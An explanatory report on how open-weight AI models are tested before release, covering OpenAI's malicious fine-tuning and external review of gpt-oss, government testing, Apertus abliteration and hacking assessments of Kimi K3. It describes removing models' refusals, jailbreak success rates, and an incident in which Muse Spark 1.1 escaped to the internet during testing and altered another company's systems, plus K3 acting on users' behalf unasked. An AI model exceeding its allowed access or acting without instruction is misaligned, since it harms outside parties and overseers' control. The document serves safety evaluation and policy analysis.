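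OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, since another open model scored nearly as high on most tests. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, the test closest to unpublished laboratory work, where gpt-oss led by about seven points, a statistically significant margin. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought one of OpenAI's charts showed a potentially substantial jump. He also noted that gpt-oss was much smaller and cheaper to run than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Wallace and colleagues concede that they looked only at test scores and that ease of use could matter too. They also warn that a series of slightly more capable releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

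### The hacking results

OpenAI tested hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to retrieve hidden text. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. On the professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. Its improvement over the unmodified model was small enough to be due to chance.

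In a harder test, models had to find weaknesses in each of five simulated networks and combine them into a complete attack. Every model scored zero without help. OpenAI's paper implies that some attempts succeeded when testers supplied a rough plan, but its model card reports that none did. OpenAI had no human baseline for either kind of test, but expected that a security professional could complete all five networks and most of the puzzles.

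Wallace and colleagues gave a plausible explanation for why fine-tuning helped so little here. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. Most failures came from general faults, such as stopping too early, misusing tools or wasting time on slow commands, and the model had already been trained extensively in that sort of work. Three other ways of improving the scores added at most four points each.

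The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker looking for flaws in public source code might be able to make that many attempts, but one attacking somebody else's live network would probably be noticed long before then.

These results reasonably reflect what gpt-oss could do with simple tools in the summer of 2025. The researchers note that more elaborate software, which helps a model track its work and delegate parts of it to other models, had improved hacking performance elsewhere. They also note that their training data contained no real, previously unknown flaws. A score of zero also doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. Later open models, such as Kimi K3, have done much better on simulated networks.

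### From the scores to a judgment

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or hacking even after malicious fine-tuning. Much of the case for this conclusion is that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did no better than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

In hacking, o3 was far below the High threshold, so the argument is fairly safe. But in biology, METR described o3 as near the threshold and noted that it had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier tests, all except ProtocolQA. In July 2025 OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology. If OpenAI was slightly too lenient when it judged o3 to be below the threshold, it could have made the same mistake with gpt-oss.

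Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model* (Greenblatt, 2025) that there was about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in retrospect count as High, and about a 35% chance that o3 would. He argued that the tests strongly indicate that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than other open models, but do not rule out that all models of this ability are dangerous enough to count as High. He was broadly happy with how OpenAI had run the tests, though he thought it had made only a low to moderate effort to get the most out of the model. Others in the discussion suspected that gpt-oss was less capable than its good benchmark results suggested.

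Wallace and colleagues wrote in the original abstract that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model", without presenting the paper as the final assessment of risk. When Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) published the paper at a machine-learning conference, they replaced the statement about the release decision with a narrower one, that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

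### How the external review worked

The three reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang. SecureBio is a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, and Kang is a computer scientist who has studied whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI and METR have both described the process, which went roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI tried out malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini and drafted a paper about the method.
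2. It sent the reviewers the draft, unpublished details of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini taking the tests.
3. The reviewers questioned the OpenAI researchers in a one-hour session.
4. They submitted recommendations. METR's went to the researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group.
5. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the recommendations, and told METR which of them it had adopted.
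6. OpenAI released the weights, with an account of the tests and the review.
7. METR compared the published paper with its recommendations and, on 23 October 2025, published its own statement.

The material the reviewers first received was therefore about a different model. One advantage was that they could criticise the method before OpenAI used it on gpt-oss, but they could not base their recommendations on the gpt-oss results. METR does not mention having access to gpt-oss before release. OpenAI also held a public red-teaming contest, but opened it only after releasing the weights.

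OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data closer to ProtocolQA, introduced TroubleshootingBench, replaced an out-of-date virology test, and reported separately how often a model failed because it refused and how often because it did not know the answer. It also clarified its assumptions about the attacker.

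It turned down three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model produce several attempts and select the best | It had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly | ProtocolQA measured something the other tests did not, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope |
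| Work out how much open models add where closed models refuse to answer | Closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would show little |

The first reason is fair for hacking, where OpenAI had tried this approach and gained little, but OpenAI had less evidence for biology. The third is also fair, but it implies that most of the tests could not measure what the reviewer wanted to know, because they lacked the kind of question a closed model would refuse.

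The dispute over ProtocolQA could have mattered more, because ProtocolQA was the only earlier biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Removing it might have pushed o3, and perhaps gpt-oss, closer to High. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have, because OpenAI did not publish how it combines the tests. Results on the new TroubleshootingBench at least support OpenAI's position, since o3 and gpt-oss both fell short of the expert baseline there too.

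### The limits on METR's review

In the model card, OpenAI wrote that it had engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" its method. METR described a narrower task, in which OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, could improve the measurement of dangerous capabilities, and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out with data that OpenAI could obtain. These rules allowed METR to suggest a better benchmark but would have ruled out a six-month laboratory study with novices, however informative. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions for reducing the risk, and METR made one, which it marked as low priority.

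METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Its involvement is evidence that OpenAI used a better method than it would have alone, but it is not an endorsement of the release. Greenblatt thought OpenAI had chosen its experts reasonably and not for a favourable answer, but he pointed out that outsiders did not know what they thought of the overall interpretation. The experts could have disagreed with OpenAI's conclusion even if they were satisfied with the tests.

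METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its statement to OpenAI for review and approval. It disclosed this at the top of the statement and wrote that it had not changed its conclusions. But it made one material edit, removing a mention of differences between the paper's early draft and published version from a passage about OpenAI's criteria for High. OpenAI requested the removal because it considers unpublished drafts confidential. Readers therefore know that the versions differed in a way relevant to the criteria, but they can't tell what the difference was.

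METR's main remaining complaint was about those criteria. It had asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for when a model counts as High, including which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that also considers how an attack might happen and what safeguards are available. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had internally registered thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

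The model card gives indicative thresholds for some individual tests, such as the expert score on TroubleshootingBench. But it doesn't give the rule for combining them, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether gpt-oss stayed below a limit the company had set beforehand. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers give specific thresholds to the public or to external reviewers before running the tests.

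### Why the two accounts give different numbers

OpenAI's figure of 22 covers all three reviewers, while METR's 17 covers only its own recommendations, six of which it classed as highly urgent. METR wrote that OpenAI had reported adopting nine of the 17, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference is probably due to the request for clear criteria, which METR classed as partly addressed and left out of its total. OpenAI listed its clarification of the criteria among the recommendations it had implemented.

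The counts of urgent items are harder to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made only five between them. Yet OpenAI counted 12 urgent items and METR counted only six of its own, which leaves six for the others, one more than their total. The most likely explanation is overlap. If METR and another reviewer made the same suggestion and only the other reviewer marked it as urgent, OpenAI might have counted it once, as urgent, while METR counted it among its less pressing items. OpenAI did not publish a list of who recommended what, so this is a guess.

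METR found that OpenAI had fully carried out five of its six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, and the accounts agree on this point. The three urgent suggestions that OpenAI refused must therefore be ones that other reviewers made or that METR had ranked lower.

The process was unusually open by industry standards. Mowshowitz quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who praised the company for fine-tuning the model, getting useful feedback and listing what it had rejected. Adler added that OpenAI had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, but had broken the promise and then quietly withdrawn it. Mowshowitz also quotes David Manheim, who thought OpenAI had handled the release as responsibly as possible but called this "a very low bar".

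### SecureBio's tests of the model

METR carried out a methodology review, which examines how a developer tested a model. Such a reviewer can notice that a test is too easy or an assumption is unrealistic, but must rely on the developer for the results. Someone who tests the model directly can get their own results and may find behaviour nobody had thought to look for.

SecureBio commented on the method and also tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on knowledge benchmarks, longer biological design problems and tasks for AI agents. Its staff red-teamed the model by hand as well. According to OpenAI, the model generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1 but was less reliable and thorough than o3. Wallace and colleagues separately report that, on average across four of the automated benchmarks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek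 R1 with a web browser.

SecureBio's testing is the strongest outside evidence about gpt-oss from before the release, but it was not fully independent, because SecureBio and OpenAI ran the automated tests together. SecureBio also finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with those models on its own, so the final version of its claim about marginal risk depended on internal work. The model card does not specify how long SecureBio had for its tests or how much control it had over them.

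SecureBio has been more explicit about such matters in its later work for OpenAI, which lets readers judge how independent those tests were. In its published results for GPT-5.5, SecureBio wrote that it had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters on biological content switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model but that SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio has also published the principles it applies to every assessment, which are based on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

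### The reuse of the results for gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI described two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which it made by fine-tuning the gpt-oss models. A company can give them a written content policy, and they label material according to it.

OpenAI did not repeat the malicious fine-tuning for its gpt-oss-safeguard models. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that these models had received no additional biological or cybersecurity data, so the earlier worst-case estimates also applied to them. OpenAI did run new tests of how the models behave in ordinary conversation, in case people used them as chatbots.

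It was reasonable for OpenAI to reuse its gpt-oss estimates for gpt-oss-safeguard. Anyone who wanted a dangerous model could already start from gpt-oss, and training a copy to label content is unlikely to teach it much about pathogens. But those estimates include the unpublished thresholds and the comparison with o3, and if OpenAI underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, it also underestimated what one could do with gpt-oss-safeguard.

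## Which open-weight models government testers examine, and when

The three outside reviewers of gpt-oss were private parties. Governments also have testers, chiefly CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain, which can draw on classified knowledge that private reviewers usually lack. Neither agency can order a developer to share an unreleased model, so they see one early only if the developer agrees. As a result, they have usually examined open-weight models after release.

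### How the two agencies get access

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its first agreements in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. These gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta is not one of these five companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the new agreements let government evaluators test for national security risks, including in classified environments.

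UK AISI also depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Meta, OpenAI and other developers supported a plan for governments to test advanced models before release, but the plan was not legally binding. The institute is not a regulator and cannot block a release.

The access an agency gets depends on its arrangement with the developer. To find out what an attacker could do with a model, the agency needs the weights or at least a version without refusals. A company that plans to release the weights to everyone a few weeks later has much less reason to withhold them than a developer of closed models does.

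Neither agency has to publish its findings. In late 2024 they issued joint reports on two closed models they had tested before release, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But a tester may have to keep its methods secret for security reasons, and if it relies on a company's continued cooperation, it has a reason to be tactful. Testers have more freedom with open-weight models, because they can download a model, test it and publish the results without anyone's permission.

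### Llama 3, Llama 4 and gpt-oss

In April 2024 Politico reported that neither Meta nor OpenAI had given the UK institute access to their forthcoming models for testing before release. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B three months later, and could have given the UK institute or its American counterpart access before then. Meta did not name the external experts it used for Llama 3 or disclose whether it used any for Llama 4.

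OpenAI did not name a government agency among its reviewers of gpt-oss, although it already had an agreement with CAISI. So for all three releases, the developers' own accounts do not disclose whether a government tested the model before release. A government may have done so confidentially, but a developer defending the release of open weights would have good reason to mention such a test, so the omission is weak evidence that there was none.

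CAISI later tested gpt-oss for comparison in an evaluation it published in December 2025, four months after the weights came out.

### The August 2026 exemption

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to their most advanced models for cybersecurity tests. Officials presented the framework to AI companies on 4 August. That day Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) reported that the framework left out open models.

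People briefed at the meetings told Axios that the framework covered closed models that had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework also stated that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

Developers of covered models could give them to the government for up to 30 days before release. Officials wanted versions as close to launch-ready as possible, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but leaves the developer less time to retrain it if testers find a serious problem. The government would store the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would run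 the review. The executive order makes the process for measuring a model's hacking abilities classified.

Although the tests are voluntary, executives told Ramkumar that skipping them would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. Developers of open-weight models did not face this pressure. Ramkumar expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most, and reported that Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

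### Reasons for the exemption

The White House has not published the framework, so outside accounts of the administration's reasons rely mostly on anonymous officials and informed guesses. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration might want more American open models after the recent alarm over Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed AI companies than of Chinese competition.

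Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, partly credited an industry campaign. According to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association were fighting proposals to restrict Chinese open models. He agreed that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but did not think this justified exempting open models from safety reviews.

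The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the exemption. It argued that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would "create paperwork without producing equal protection". The difference is real, but it seems a better argument for testing open models early than for exempting them, since their developers cannot withdraw them after release.

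MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after releasing the model to the public through an API. At the time, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy saw no sense in exempting the new version from review because its weights would be published.

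He also answered the objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He pointed out that people can also fine-tune closed models to weaken their safeguards, or train other models on closed models' answers. This reply is not very convincing because the developer of a closed model can refuse to fine-tune it or cut off a suspicious customer. It would be simpler to test the open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

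MacCarthy would go further and ban open models that fail the review. Critics usually object that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only people who obey the law. He replied that most people get large models from a few hosting sites and cloud companies, which American law can reach. A ban could therefore keep a dangerous model away from ordinary companies and some casual misusers. It would do less against a well-equipped attacker who already had a copy, so it would work best if the review came before publication.

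Even an expanded framework might not cover the open models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Including open weights would mainly bring in American developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, still thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

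### Changes since August

The exemption soon began to look temporary. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported on 5 August that officials had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. About a week later, WIRED reported that the White House was almost certain to add them. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in* (2026) described this as a reversal, or at least a softening, of the position officials had given companies earlier that month.

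The news site Phoenix published a fuller summary of WIRED's report in Chinese on its technology channel. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a White House official expected the framework to cover open models within the next few months. Open models would need testing before release once they matched the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Weaker ones would presumably still need no review.

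The officials worried that exempting open models from testing, though meant to help them, could hurt them. If only closed models could get the government's approval, businesses might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies would have less reason to develop them. But some officials also feared that removing the exemption would slow development, because a test could last up to 30 days.

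The administration's secrecy makes it hard to tell what happened next. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none to hide how the programme worked. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested a copy under freedom of information law. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication in September. It added that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the companies most affected by a change knew the least about the rules.

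The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covered as one of the unanswered questions. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open two days later. It is unclear whether the exemption still applied.

### CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking

If a company has no agreement with CAISI, the agency can still test its open model once the weights are released. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation 36 days later, on 12 December. CAISI compared the model with six others on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. The table gives some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved.

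| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 91.8 |

CAISI concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but still behind the leading American ones. It judged the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. On the two hacking tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench but no higher on Cybench, where gpt-oss was well ahead of it.

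CAISI also measured how often the model repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked about sensitive subjects. The model did so in about 26% of cases in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese rate was about the same as that of an earlier DeepSeek model, which was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A company choosing a model for Chinese-speaking customers would want to know this, and could find out before installing it.

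The evaluation is less useful for judging whether Moonshot should have published the weights. CAISI tested general scientific knowledge but did not report whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or what a version trained to be dangerous could do. People had also been downloading the model for five weeks before CAISI published its results, though Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month on Hugging Face as gpt-oss had in its first month.

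With Kimi K3, Moonshot opened an API first, which let CAISI and UK AISI publish their assessment before the weights were due.

### The review of Apertus 1.5

A group of Swiss public institutions arranged an earlier review for Apertus 1.5, which they released in October 2026. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the project. The model comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the project publishes the training data and code as well as the weights. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that the team ran manual safety tests on every release candidate, and that a single risk that was both likely and severe could block publication.

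The project also gave three outside bodies early access:

- Spiez Laboratory, which belongs to Switzerland's civil protection office, assessed whether the models could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence ministry, assessed the overall risk and took part in the hacking tests.
- Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a private security firm, assessed how useful the models were for hacking.

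The project also gave external evaluators access to "abliterated" versions, from which it had removed the internal direction associated with refusal. Abliteration served the same purpose as OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, but it requires fewer resources and is less severe because it removes refusals without teaching the model anything new.

The abliterated models produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but none of the recipes examined contained enough information to make the weapon at home or added anything to what was already on the web. The team focused on the threat from a moderately skilled person working at home, so it left out tests on producing biological and nuclear weapons. It considered those tests important for the most advanced models but less so for a model of this size.

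Orange Cyberdefense found that Apertus was of limited use to attackers and much weaker than other common open-weight models. It was also too unreliable at producing structured output to automate attacks. The safety team judged that these findings were no reason to block the release.

The refusals were not very strong. The smaller model complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests on one benchmark, but with 31.5% when the requests used jailbreaks written by people. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defence against misuse is the models' limited ability. The team also tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and found more failures in Serbian, such as not consistently warning users about harmful health advice. The team released the models anyway because they did better than other widely used open models.

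The safety and security lead added a recommendation on whether to release the models, and the full report went to the decision-makers. This process is better than anything Meta described for Llama 4, because outsiders could examine dangerous versions while the project could still cancel the release. But the decision was also easier because the model was fairly weak, so the case does not show what the project would do if a government laboratory objected to a strong one.

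Readers cannot fully check the review either. The project chose the outside evaluators and summarised Orange's findings itself. It did not publish separate verdicts from the two government bodies or say how long they had for the review. It withheld the criteria for the manual tests because they could help attackers, though it offers the full report on request.

A separate trial of the weights shows more directly what early access can achieve. One month before release, about 50 engineers and other experts from 15 organisations checked whether the models were ready for practical use. One of the organisations, OnPrem.ai, found that a faulty setting let the 70B model keep generating text after it called a tool, producing a made-up result for the tool. Before the public could download the model, the project corrected the setting and OnPrem.ai confirmed that the correction worked.

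### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some pre-release work compulsory. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the European market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

The Act excuses genuinely open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, and the Commission can designate other models. Developers of these models must:

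- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess a model before putting it on the market and send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for such evaluators and found none. The companies choose the evaluators, and the AI Office does not have to approve a model before release. OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

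Opening an API also counts as putting a model on the market. A developer that offers an API in Europe before publishing the weights must therefore do this work before the API opens.

These rules would have had little effect on the main Llama and gpt-oss releases. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, well above the threshold, but released it a year before the duties began. Llama 4 also came out before the duties began. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after they took effect, but the computing time it reported for the larger model suggests that training took less than 10^25 operations. Apertus 1.5's developers voluntarily published a document under the Code that covers transparency and copyright, but not safety.

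*Beyond the Binary* argued in February 2026 that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for the risks of open weights. For example, the AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but the developer of an open-weight model could not fully comply.

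## Testing between API access and publication of the weights

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to API customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. During those 11 days, outsiders could test the finished model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. Two government agencies tested it and published their findings four days before the weights were due. Moonshot released the weights on schedule anyway, and there is no public sign that it changed them in response to the findings.

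### What an API customer can find out

While a model is available only through an API, anyone with an account can run benchmarks, connect the model to hacking tools, try jailbreaks and count refusals, then publish the results without the developer's approval. Customers can also look for ordinary defects. For example, Moonshot warned at launch that K3 sometimes made unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions were unclear, and customers could check this by giving it vague tasks.

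Other tests cannot be run until the weights are published. Axios reported on launch day, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run K3 themselves. API customers also can't switch off the developer's filters, so their tests may measure the filters instead of the model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) later found that K3 behaved very differently on Moonshot's filtered service than on another company's unfiltered copy, though the two tests also used different reasoning settings.

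A tester therefore learns more when a hosted model helps with an attack than when it doesn't. If it helps, the downloaded version almost certainly will too, since it will run without any filters. If it refuses or fails, the tester still doesn't know what it could do after someone removed its refusals and trained it on hacking.

### Kimi K3 from launch to assessment

In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI said it was settling technical details with the businesses that would host the model and with the maintainers of open-source software before publishing the weights. It did not present this interval as a safety measure. The post lists three limitations of the model, none of which concerns misuse.

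Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot also sold API access by the amount of text processed, so this may not have shut out serious testers, but the interval before the weights are published is useful only to people who can get an account.

Some observers did not assume that Moonshot would release the weights. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* about what would follow "if they go through with releasing the weights". He argued that most AI policy assumes a few companies control powerful models and can intervene in how people use them, and that publishing K3 would undermine this assumption.

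UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, a week after the launch. CAISI had needed 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking, whose weights were already public. The agencies were faster this time partly because they tested much less. They tested only hacking, and ran a selective set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

### How the agencies tested K3

The first test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model a known vulnerability and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The 41 tasks use real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. TechInformed explains that the benchmark grades 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. A model can therefore earn a moderate score without completing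 an attack.

The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them. The model starts with access to the network, then has to survey its surroundings, steal login details, move from machine to machine, tamper with the company's software supply chain and take data out. Later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

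The table compares K3 with the leading American closed models and with GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the best open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American score on ExploitBench.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
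| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was thus better at hacking than any other open-weight model the agencies had tested, but far behind the best closed models. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

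UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attempting attacks. The gap in the table is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the agencies switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, while the versions on sale have them switched on. A criminal would have to get past those safeguards to obtain the scores in the last column, but could use K3 as it was.

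### The limits of the assessment

The agencies called their work preliminary. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone but had used a wider range of tasks for the other models, so the estimate for K3 was less certain. The network result is also uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

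The simulated network had no defenders, a deliberate route for the attacker, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The assessment did not cover biological or chemical weapons, and the agencies did not report testing a fine-tuned version.

The Decoder suggested that K3 may be weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of this practice, known as distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would include few good examples of hacking. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, the low scores are less reassuring, because K3 could improve quickly once someone supplied the missing examples.

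### What Moonshot did next

The assessment did not visibly change Moonshot's plans. Less than two days before the deadline, Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), still had a countdown clock and an offer to email people when the weights were public. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded on 27 July that Moonshot had released the weights as promised, in files totalling 1.56 terabytes. Seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Moonshot published its technical report at the same time as the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, so outsiders could not use it to plan tests in the interval before the release.

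Moonshot does not appear to have replied publicly to the assessment. It could have changed the weights without saying so, and the only good way to find out would be to repeat the agencies' tests on the published version. UK AISI said in July that it intended to test K3 more fully once the weights were out. The two agencies added no such results when they updated their joint assessment on 12 August, and UK AISI's blog still listed no follow-up by 25 November.

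Moonshot had few useful options in those four days. It could hardly have retrained and retested a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, and users with the weights could have removed new filters or stronger refusals. Moonshot could have postponed publication, and the assessment included findings for and against doing so. K3 would be the most dangerous open-weight model for hacking so far, but people could already buy access to several closed models that were much better at it. The agencies did not recommend either postponing or going ahead.

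The assessment was still useful to companies, which learned from it four days before the release that an openly available model would soon be able to break into poorly defended networks. But most organisations take far longer than four days to fix known weaknesses.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took more precautions with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and tried to make it less dangerous before opening the API on 23 October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026), Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November. It released them that day, 12 days after the API opened, an interval about as long as K3's. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release a day later.

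According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training text and from its practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept the material that taught general programming. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without these removals scored 90.5%.

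K3.1 Pro therefore failed 19% of the test instead of 9.5%, twice as much as it otherwise would have. But K3 had scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The precaution reduced the new model's gain over K3 from 57.5 points to 48, or by only about a sixth. Hacking depends heavily on the ability to read and write code, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

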